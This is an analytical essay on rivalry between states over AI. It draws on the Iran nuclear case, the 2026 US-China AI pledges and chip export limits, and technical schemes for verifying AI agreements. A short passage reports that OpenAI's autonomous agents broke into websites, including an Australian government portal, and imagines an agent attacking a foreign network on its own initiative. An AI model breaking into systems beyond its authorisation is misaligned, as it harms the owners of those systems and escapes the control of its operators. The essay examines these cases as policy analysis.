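Belfield listed three options for a state that fears its rival's AI: acquiescence, coercion and agreement. Iran's opponents tried both coercion and agreement over its nuclear programme. In 2002 an exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites. Iran halted its organised weapons project the next year and suspended uranium enrichment under agreements with Britain, France and Germany. It resumed enrichment in 2006, and the UN imposed sanctions later that year. Around 2010 the Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's enrichment centrifuges. Iran replaced them and did not respond with military force, although its hackers later attacked American banks.

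Under the 2015 agreement, Iran accepted strict limits and close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. It could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% a bomb normally requires, and could keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. American officials estimated that the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb rose from two or three months to about a year.

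The "snapback" clause in the Iran nuclear deal was meant to make the penalty for cheating automatic. If any party reported a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return.

Nothing similar bound the United States. The agreement was not a treaty, and in March 2015, during the negotiations, 47 Republican senators published a letter telling Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke it. Donald Trump did so in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He and other critics complained that the main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years, by which time sanctions relief would have made Iran richer. In the terms of the formal models, the critics feared a power shift towards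 Iran, and the change of American president that led to the withdrawal was a type shift.

Iran could punish the withdrawal only by breaking the limits itself. It began doing so in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. This put pressure on Washington but also made Iran's promise not to build a bomb harder to believe. When the Biden administration tried to revive the agreement, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it again, which no American president could give.

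### From threats to open war

By October 2023, Iran could have produced enough material for a bomb within weeks. Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, describes how Iran tried to use this position as a deterrent. Hamas attacked Israel that month, and in the first months of the regional war that followed, fear that Iran would expand its programme probably made the United States more cautious. In spring 2024, as the fighting spread, Iranian officials threatened for the first time to build nuclear weapons if Israel crossed certain lines. The threats failed to deter Israel, and they made the United States more willing to support a formal censure of Iran at the UN's nuclear agency that June. By the end of 2024, Israel had badly weakened Iran's allies in Lebanon and Gaza and destroyed Iran's best air defences.

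Iran then made fewer threats and put more effort into diplomacy. But its scientists were secretly doing research that would shorten the path to a weapon, and American and Israeli intelligence knew it. American agencies still judged that Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, had not decided to build one. As Brewer observes, the difference between doing this research and deciding to build a weapon may have seemed unimportant to governments watching a state so close to having one.

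Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. The United States joined the attack and dropped 14 large earth-penetrating bombs. Trump claimed that the strikes had obliterated the programme, but according to early intelligence assessments reported in *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025), they had delayed it by only months. The bombs could not reach all of the enriched uranium in Iran's deep tunnels. In *Can Iran still build nuclear weapons after the US bombing?* (2025), an analyst at the defence institute RUSI also noted that destroying buildings and killing scientists would not erase what Iran had learned.

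The delay may have lasted longer than first estimated. In October 2026 Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the Security Council that his agency had seen no attempt to rebuild any of the damaged sites since June 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). But satellites cannot see everything, and Iran may have held back because it expected to lose anything it rebuilt.

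Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback clause of the Iran nuclear deal in August 2025, seven weeks before it would have expired, and UN sanctions returned a month later. The mechanism worked as designed despite Russian and Chinese opposition, but it did not restore the limits on Iran's nuclear programme or bring inspectors back to the bombed sites.

American and Iranian officials resumed talks in February 2026. On 28 February, while the talks continued, the United States and Israel attacked again, this time to topple the government, and killed Khamenei. Iran had answered earlier attacks with some restraint, but now it struck American bases and energy sites across the Gulf and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed. Brewer sees this as a reminder that a target shows restraint only while it believes the attacker's aims are limited.

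A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June both broke down. According to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026), the United States and Iran were still in a standoff over the strait on 1 December, with the US blockading Iranian ports and mediators trying to restart talks.

### Promises that neither side could make believable

Iran could not convince its enemies that it would stop short of a bomb. Brewer cites Tristan Volpe's argument that a state very close to a weapon can easily threaten to build one but struggles to make a believable promise not to. Iran could have made its promise more believable by giving up its enriched uranium, but it would have lost much of its bargaining power and what it saw as its insurance against attack.

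The United States could not convince Iran that compliance would bring lasting safety. It had left an agreement that Iran was keeping, and it or its ally had attacked Iran twice during talks. In November 2026, Iran's demands included an end to the blockade, relief from sanctions and a formal declaration that the war was over. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reported that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said many of these demands already carried Trump's signature. Another signature would presumably do little to reassure Tehran.

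Israel was not a party to the 2015 agreement and had promised nothing. Brewer thinks American opposition, more than fear of an Iranian bomb, kept Israel from bombing the main nuclear sites in 2024. Israel's restraint ended when Washington dropped its opposition. An AI agreement between two powers would have the same gap if an ally of one of them felt threatened and could act alone.

Inspection of Iran's nuclear programme has become part of the dispute. The IAEA last located 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% in June 2025, enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further, and it does not know where the material is now. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors were to visit the next day. The Israeli attack prevented the visit, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. In November 2026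 Iran refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites until the war had ended permanently. One of its deputy foreign ministers suggested that the request was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. He had an obvious motive to say so, but Trump had also talked publicly about which Iranian site he would bomb next, according to Israel National News' *Iran insists demands must be met before Strait of Hormuz reopens*.

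Horschig (2025) argued in *What the Iran Strikes Mean for Nuclear Diplomacy* that the June strikes had not set back efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and may even have strengthened them. That could still be true of other countries, which have seen what happened to Iran. It is harder to defend for Iran itself, because the IAEA's board referred the country to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years.

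The commitment problem explains only part of the war. Israel's tolerance for risk changed after the Hamas attack of October 2023, and Iran's sudden weakness made heavy losses from an attack seem unlikely. By 2026, mass protests in Iran had also raised hopes of bringing down its government. But mistrust prevented the obvious alternative, a deal in which Iran would have given up its most dangerous material in return for a guarantee of safety.

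### Allison's count of power transitions

Graham Allison studied a wider question, whether a rising power and the leading power it challenges end up at war. He found 16 such rivalries over the past 500 years, 12 of which led to war. Even if these were a random sample, 16 cases are so few that the true rate of war could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

Allison's cases are not a random sample. Critics, including the political scientist Steve Chan, object to how he selected and classified them. He had to decide which states counted as rising and which rivalries were serious enough to include, and a rivalry that ended in war is easier to notice than one that faded. Some of the wars fit his pattern poorly. The First World War began with a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, though Allison lists it as a German challenge to Britain. Japan had no prospect of overtaking the United States,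 whose economy was several times larger, when it attacked in 1941.

The two rivalries on his list that began after 1945, the Cold War and the rise of reunified Germany within Europe, both ended without a war between the main parties. Two cases are weak evidence, and Germany's neighbours were its allies, but these are the only cases from the nuclear age, so the 75% rate is a poor guide to the United States and China. The rate does show that leading states have often failed to settle peacefully with their challengers, as the formal models predict.

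### What carries over to AI

No state has bombed the nuclear programme of a nuclear-armed great power. Some American officials wanted to attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and Moscow considered striking China in 1969, when China had very few nuclear weapons, but both governments held back. An attacker usually has to act before the target gets the bomb, and the United States and China have both had it for decades. The record therefore gives little reason to expect early missile strikes on data centres in a contest over AI between them, unless leaders come to believe that AI will soon make their own nuclear weapons useless, a prospect no government in these cases faced.

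Kocher thought an American preventive war against China unlikely because China already had nuclear weapons and any large naval build-up would be slow and easy to see. AI could shift the balance of power faster and would be harder to observe, so only his first reason applies to it.

Covert sabotage has a better precedent in Stuxnet, which did real damage to a determined state's nuclear programme without starting a war, although Iran had no nuclear weapons and fewer ways to retaliate than China or the United States would have. AI projects would also be harder to cripple than Osirak, because a finished model, unlike enriched uranium, can be copied. Chips are the nearest equivalent to a reactor, because they are expensive and slow to replace.

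A modest delay could matter more in AI, however, which makes sabotage more tempting. Six months made little difference to nuclear programmes that took a decade or more, but the same delay would erase the lead of a country that was six months ahead in AI.

The finding that early strikes work best would apply especially strongly to AI, because a government that waited for clear evidence of a dangerous system might find that the developer had already copied it to other sites. If the government acted earlier, it would be attacking what looked like ordinary commercial research, on evidence no better than the United States had about Iraq in 2003. Iran's experience suggests that the attacker would also know less afterwards, since a state would be unlikely to let foreign inspectors into the data centres that survived an attack.

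## What governments and AI developers have done, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have begun to make promises to each other about AI, though none of them limits what either country may build. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in War on the Rocks. The United States had already adopted the same rule in a 2022 review of its nuclear policy, and no leader of either country is likely to want a machine to make that decision. The promise is therefore weak evidence that either government would accept a limit it disliked. Each government did learn from it that the other took the same view, which neither could have been sure of beforehand.

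American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but they held no second meeting before Biden left office.

### What the two governments wrote in September 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the subject again in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes the fact sheet the White House issued afterwards, and *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* (The Straits Times) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's version.

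| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | A "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Emergencies | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout |

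The two texts match on everything of practical importance, which is good evidence that both governments had accepted the same thing. They differ on what to call the technology. The White House announced that the two sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry kept writing "AI". The difference has no practical effect, but officials had prepared both texts carefully and still gave different accounts of the simplest point in the agreement.

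Neither text defines an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor, asked in comments to the news agency AFP whether the term would cover a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. Each of those events would probably involve a different ministry. In mid-November the channel was still not working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), and senior officials were relying on direct contact.

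The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and a Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, lead the talks. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides were preparing the next round, planned for 27 November, as part of their existing trade consultations. It is unclear whether that round took place. This arrangement puts powerful officials who meet often in charge of the talks, but it also makes the talks vulnerable to tariff disputes.

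### The understanding of 19 November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the main achievements of the trip. VOA notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

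The Chinese government's account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". That wording does not mention military use, so the only evidence for the military pledge is one American official's description of a private conversation.

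Bessent also described the agreement in three different ways. In remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first spoke of humans being involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then ruled out autonomy only for "major military actions", and later spoke only of how a major operation is "launched". Taken literally, the first version would forbid the guns on American and Chinese warships that can fire at an incoming missile without waiting for an order. Under the last version, a general could order an attack and let a thousand drones choose their own targets.

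Someone would also have to decide what counts as human involvement, because a government could have a person approve every decision and still leave most of the deciding to machines. An officer who studies the evidence for an hour before approving a strike is involved, but in a sense so is one who approves a machine's list of 200 targets in a minute. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than an enemy can. He thinks that without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

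The technology news site TechRadar reported on 28 November that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be difficult even with precise terms. After an attack, the victim can see where the missiles came from but not who approved the launch. The attacker could produce a signed order, whether or not the person who signed it had a real choice. Very fast reactions might show that a state was violating the arrangement, since no official can approve a response in half a second. An exercise or a defector might also reveal how its forces really work, but most of this evidence would arrive late or not at all.

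In the terms of the signalling models, the pledge is a cheap assurance, because breaking it would have few consequences for either president. The two presidents signed nothing, a breach carries no penalty, and Xi could deny having agreed to Bessent's wording. A breach might embarrass Trump, whose own Treasury Secretary advertised the deal, but only if it became known.

The pledge may hold in peacetime anyway, because commanders have their own reasons for not wanting software to start a battle, but war could change that. Suppose both sides need 20 minutes to answer an attack if an officer must approve each response and two minutes if software decides. Neither has an advantage while both require an officer's approval. But if one side thinks the other has stopped, it will expect to be 18 minutes behind unless it stops too. It would then abandon the pledge out of fear, even if it had never planned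 to. Since neither side can see into the other's command posts, a rumour might be enough to cause this.

The understanding also does not address the central fear about a deploying state, because it covers who makes a decision but does not limit what they may decide. If AI one day enabled an American president to disarm China, he could study the plan and order the attack himself without breaking the promise.

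### The case for small steps

War on the Rocks treats these agreements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that rivals take to become more transparent to each other and avoid an accidental war. It argues that judging them as arms control is a mistake because they have no inspections or penalties and do not change the balance of power.

The case for the incident channel is stronger. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks online with little supervision, and one could break into a foreign power grid without any government having ordered it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by AFP, points out that it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that such a break-in was not a deliberate attack. Both would want to clear up the mistake, so neither would need an incentive to tell the truth. They would lack only information, which they could share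 by telephone. War on the Rocks mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the two countries in spring 2026, during the American campaign against Iran.

The superpowers used their hotline in this way during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Barack Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election, which shows that governments can use such a channel to threaten as well as to explain. A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

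A caller may also be lying, since a government that had ordered the break-in would blame a runaway agent too. The other side would have to judge the claim by what came with it, such as technical logs or an offer to help repair the damage. The channel would become more useful as each government learned whether the other's past explanations were true. The survey of Americans who read about China's deal with Vietnam suggests that a record like this makes later assurances easier to believe.

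War on the Rocks adds that agreed practices can give early warning, because a state that abandons them draws attention. Russia abandoned one in 2023, when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement. The incident channel could give such a warning if one side stopped answering, but the November pledge could not, because nobody outside a command post would notice if a state abandoned it.

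Bessent had also said before the summit he expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Common tests might eventually help the two governments agree on which systems are dangerous. But exchanging best practices does not oblige anyone to follow them, and War on the Rocks warns that negotiating such measures can become an end in itself. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thinks Trump is willing to talk partly because he is confident the United States is ahead, so his interest might fade if China caught up.

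### The same week's restrictions

Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and his administration went on competing throughout the talks.

| November 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 | The State Department announces an AI supply-chain declaration with nine partner countries |
| 16 | The Commerce Department issues new limits on Chinese access to American chips |
| 17 | China's foreign ministry condemns the limits |
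| 19 | The limits take effect, and Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 20 | Bessent describes the military understanding and defends the limits in the same interview |

The new limits closed a gap in the older American controls, which restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies but still let those companies rent time on the same chips in someone else's data centre, for example in Malaysia. In May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that the sales restrictions covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

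The new rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of computing power. That is roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, whereas developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

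Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk that someone will pass them on. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they file reports. Singapore had joined the American supply-chain declaration a day earlier.

American policy had moved the other way in January, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began reviewing applications to sell China chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The conditions in the Federal Register cap shipments of each chip to China and Macau at half the number sold for use in the United States. Buyers must also screen out unauthorised remote users. The H200 was still the best chip China could buy in November, but Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while their country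 built its own chip industry. If that continues, a threat to cut off the H200 will put little pressure on China.

### How Beijing answered, and whether this was coercion

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the November limits "a typical example of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. He said they ran "counter to the common understanding between the two sides" and that China would take necessary measures to protect its interests. A spokeswoman had earlier objected to the supply-chain declaration as the work of a closed and exclusive group. Xi still met Trump two days after Guo's protest, and neither side appears to have made the AI talks conditional on the other's trade policy.

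The November limits were meant to deny China computing power whatever it promised. They were hardly coercive towards China, because Washington demanded nothing from Beijing and did not offer to lift them in return for anything. They are more coercive towards other countries, since the Commerce Department threatens import restrictions and tighter controls against governments that tolerate evasion.

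The limits were not a response to distrust of the November pledge either. They came three days before the summit but had been in preparation for much longer. The House of Representatives passed a bill against remote access in January, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* describes officials completing work on the rule before its release. The main influence on their timing was probably a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. Rush Doshi, who advised the Biden administration on China, thinks the controversy, which led to Nvidia's chief executive losing his job, drove the decision. Trump suggested that his Commerce Secretary might have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Fear of damaging relations with China may therefore have delayed the limits until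 domestic pressure became stronger.

This looks like ordinary rivalry, with mistrust as a background factor. The Commerce Department justified the limits by citing what China might do with powerful AI, including designing weapons and running cyberattacks. If Washington could rely on a Chinese promise to use rented chips only for peaceful purposes, it would have less reason to withhold them. But neither government seems to have proposed such a promise, so the episode does not show a state applying pressure because it disbelieved one.

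The restrictions may still make later pledges harder to believe. Guo accused the United States of violating an understanding, while Bessent insisted that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". Both governments could be sincere if they left unclear what they had promised about trade. A Chinese official who thinks Washington broke its word on 16 November has some reason to doubt what Trump said on the 19th. The official may also have noticed that *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, describes the limits as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent heads the Treasury, so he negotiates AI safety with China and also oversaw the new restrictions on it.

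### Can a government vouch for its companies?

Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. This would bring the talks closer to the technology, and would also require each government to answer for companies it does not run.

AI companies' own promises are a poor basis for international commitments. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic made the change openly, which is better than quietly ignoring the old rule. But the pledge failed under pressure that a promise between states would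 also face. It was hard to keep because a company that pauses alone loses the market to its competitors, and nobody outside Anthropic could enforce it.

A rule that applied to every developer would remove some of this pressure. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord under which the companies would maintain internal controls, hire outside auditors and set up a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. An American negotiator who cited it in Beijing would be relying on voluntary promises from six companies, at least one of which had revised an important promise that year.

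The US government could do more to restrain AI developers if it wanted to. The November chip limits bind private companies by law, with licences, reports and deadlines, and they took effect three days after officials published them. No similar rule obliges a developer to pause. At the APEC summit Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, though he also said that "we have to watch it". A Chinese observer could reasonably conclude that Washington can control its AI companies but has chosen to do so mainly where their business helps China. This unwillingness is worse for the credibility of a US pledge than inability would be, but it is also easier to fix, since Congress or a later president could choose differently.

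Even a willing government can report only what it knows. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents broke into several websites, including an Australian government data portal, and it did not tell Australia straight away. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack, but China would have more. Suppose an American company's agent enters a Chinese government system, and the company takes three weeks to notice and another week to tell Washington. A hotline that connects the two capitals in ten minutes would save little time. Chinese investigators may have traced the intrusion to American servers in the first week. If they asked about it then, American officials would truthfully deny knowing about it, and their explanation three weeks later would sound like an excuse.

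The incident channel therefore needs domestic laws requiring developers to report quickly when their agents enter foreign systems. It would also help if developers kept records of what their agents were told to do, because a victim will want to know whether a person ordered the intrusion. The November understanding does not cover an agent that attacks a foreign network on its own initiative. No human is involved in such an attack, but the operation is not military and no state launched it.

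China's government has more direct power over its companies, which makes its promises about them easier to keep. For the same reason, foreign governments will be less likely to believe its denials of responsibility for a Chinese company's actions. Bessent has already complained of "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks. Chinese developers have published the weights of many of their models, so anyone can run and alter them. Beijing could not recall those copies even if it had promised to.

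## Technical studies: what a rival state could verify

Washington and Beijing have so far made promises about AI that contain almost nothing an inspector could measure. An inspector could measure much more under a limit on large AI projects, because such projects need thousands of specialised chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, sets out what a rival would have to check for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

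Under one scheme, each state declares its large data centres and the work it does there. Its rival must establish that the state did the declared work, that this work follows the rules, that the declared data centres do nothing else, and that no undeclared data centres exist. A state that wanted to cheat would do so in whichever way was least likely to be caught. If three of these checks would each catch cheating 95% of the time and the fourth only 30%, the rival should expect to catch it about 30% of the time.

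### Why some claims are harder to check

Chips are fairly easy to count because few factories can make the best ones, and inspectors can walk through a data centre and check its chips against a list. A state's claim that it has no hidden data centre is much harder to verify, because one photograph could disprove it but no number of photographs could prove it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) calls this an asymmetric burden of proof. The most a rival can do is search widely enough that it would probably find a large secret project.

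A claim about how a state uses a model is hard to check because the same chips can do civilian or military work. A finished model may also do harm while running on too few chips for most methods to detect. Limits on training or test scores may themselves fail to achieve the real aim, such as preventing dangerous abilities.

Harack and colleagues found that detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons were the least verifiable of the agreements they examined, and they expect only limited verification of such rules even after five years of serious effort. They leave out promises about intentions because no observation could confirm or refute them. State A's pledge in the opening example, never to use AI to look for ways of disabling B's nuclear forces, is therefore close to the hardest kind to check.

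*The Manhattan Trap* is more optimistic about verification. It argues that a project to build superintelligence would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy, and that inspection has worked before under these conditions. This is plausible for a single enormous government project, but less so if a state trains its model across many ordinary data centres. Harack and colleagues assume that such training will become practical with little loss of efficiency.

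### Observation from outside

Satellites can already photograph large construction sites, and infrared images can show the heat these sites give off. A rival state can collect these images without permission, and it learns little beyond a site's location and rough size. It could use the location to plan an attack, but the Cold War superpowers accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

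A state could avoid the cameras by building underground or underwater, disguising a data centre as something else, or spreading the work over many small sites. Each method brings other risks. For example, few companies know how to build data centres underwater, so a state that hired one would be trusting the company's employees to keep the secret.

Electricity use seen from a distance doesn't reliably identify a data centre, because factories also use a lot of power. Meters inside a data centre may be able to distinguish training a model from running one, but not permitted training from forbidden training. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images and simple power readings as supplements to stronger methods. Spying can provide some of the missing information, though Harack and colleagues doubt that it could give a government reliable, continuous knowledge of everything a rival's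 chips compute.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

Inspectors could also begin interviewing staff and taking confidential reports without waiting for new technology. Large AI projects involve many people who might reveal a violation. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others, such as those who built and maintained the data centres.

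Suppose each of 287 people had a 0.5% chance of revealing a violation in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would do so is 76%, but for a team of 30 it is only 14%. A state could therefore reduce the risk of exposure by confining forbidden work to a small, closely watched group, and this will become easier as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues suggest training those systems to report violations themselves, but admit that people could remove the behaviour.

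Fear affects everyone in a group at once, so each person's chance of speaking up is not really independent of the others'. Even the vast Soviet germ weapons programme stayed largely hidden until a scientist defected. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors meet employees regularly in person, to make silence harder to enforce. Employees could also read some of their employer's declarations, so that they would recognise a lie. Engineers know a great deal that a rival would like to learn, so both sides would have to agree beforehand on what inspectors may ask.

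Harack and colleagues agree that states could set up such a system comparatively quickly, but they would not rely on it as the main support for an agreement.

### Chip registries and inspections

A registry would record the owner and location of every advanced AI chip from the factory to its destruction. Inspectors would check a random sample, perhaps using sealed cameras and hard-to-forge identity marks. This would show whether large numbers of chips had gone missing, which is the best available evidence about hidden data centres. The registry would reveal who owns the chips and where they are, but not the models or data on them.

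The IAEA already uses cameras designed to reveal tampering. It also visits nuclear plants during construction to check for hidden rooms. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares each of the agency's methods with what an AI agreement might need.

The main gap is the chips sold before anyone kept a registry. Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023, according to an estimate that Baker and colleagues cite. A state could hide some of its old stock, report working chips as destroyed, or buy from smugglers. It might also use the most powerful gaming chips, which Harack and colleagues describe as nearly as capable as specialised ones. They advise governments to start tracking chips now and keep AI data centres away from military sites, so that later inspections will expose fewer secrets.

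### Records of training runs

To find out what the chips did, inspectors could ask for a record of each training run, including the data, the code and copies of the model saved along the way. They would then repeat random stretches of the run on chips they trusted, using the same data and code. If each repeat started from one saved copy and approximately reproduced the next, the record would probably be genuine.

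A cheating state might forge a record of harmless training to account for chips it had used to train something else. It could also design the data or code to fool the test. Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries among the problems researchers still have to solve.

Inspectors would also need to know that the records covered all the work. They could attach power meters to the chips and look for declared jobs that ran suspiciously slowly or used too much electricity. They could also install network taps, devices that copy a sample of the data passing between chips. But meters are imprecise. If they can account for only 95% of the computing in a data centre with 100,000 chips, a state could divert the equivalent of 5,000 chips unnoticed. Taps with access to all the traffic would require manufacturers to redesign some of the equipment around the chips.

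These records contain a developer's most valuable secrets, so Harack and colleagues propose that the two sides jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. When a company trains a model, its equipment would produce a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the data that does not reveal them. If the company later substituted a cleaner version, the code would no longer match. The data centre would run the inspectors' tests on the real data and release only the results. The tests would also stay secret, since a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass.

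Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install suitable devices in as little as several months of focused work. A complete system would take longer. They judge that states cannot verify rules about data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues say the work may be slow because inspectors might need a sensor for every chip, or millions in all. They also expect that a determined state could get round the technical methods until research has made substantial progress.

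### Chips that confirm what they computed

Inspectors would need fewer separate devices if the AI chips could report on their own activity. Secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, and that software could keep a signed record of the chip's work. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data so that each learns the result but not the other's secrets. Nvidia's recent chips already have a version of confidential computing.

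Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one of them. Harack thinks others could use the same approach at scale today for commercial models. He would not trust it to protect state secrets, because its designers did not build it to withstand the United States or China. The demonstration also involved willing partners, so it provides little evidence of how well the technology would work against a state trying to cheat.

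The record of secure hardware justifies his caution. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security chip, and in 2024 researchers found 55 flaws in related Intel and AMD technology. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw once the chip is made. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips would cost about $120 billion. Adding new security features to future chips would take several years. Harack and colleagues also note that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

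*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called for exercises in which experts try to defeat a proposed inspection system. A year later, Baker and colleagues still listed such exercises as future work. Most of the evidence about these methods therefore comes from careful design on paper. Researchers can find obvious weaknesses this way, but they cannot predict what a well-funded intelligence agency would find.

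### Three designs for an agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a halt led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit low enough to rule out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which used about four times as much. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models, but anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

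If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the upper limit. This figure assumes that training methods don't improve. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in under seven months.

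The proposal would therefore also ban research that makes general AI systems more capable or inspection less effective. It estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and spies. Inspectors would also check that permitted training used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would suggest secret research. Enforcing the research ban is the least convincing part of the proposal, since a new idea leaves much less physical evidence than a data centre and smaller experiments might go unnoticed.

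*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes chips that could enforce the rules themselves. A separate processor, sealed in the same tamper-resistant case as the AI chip, would block work that broke an agreed rule. Neither side would trust a processor made by the other, so each device could contain one from each side and shut down if their outputs differed. The paper also suggests that each side could build the protective cases for the other's chips, because the builder would want those cases to be hard to open. The paper rules this out for the processors, since a hidden flaw might let the builder interfere with the other side's chips.

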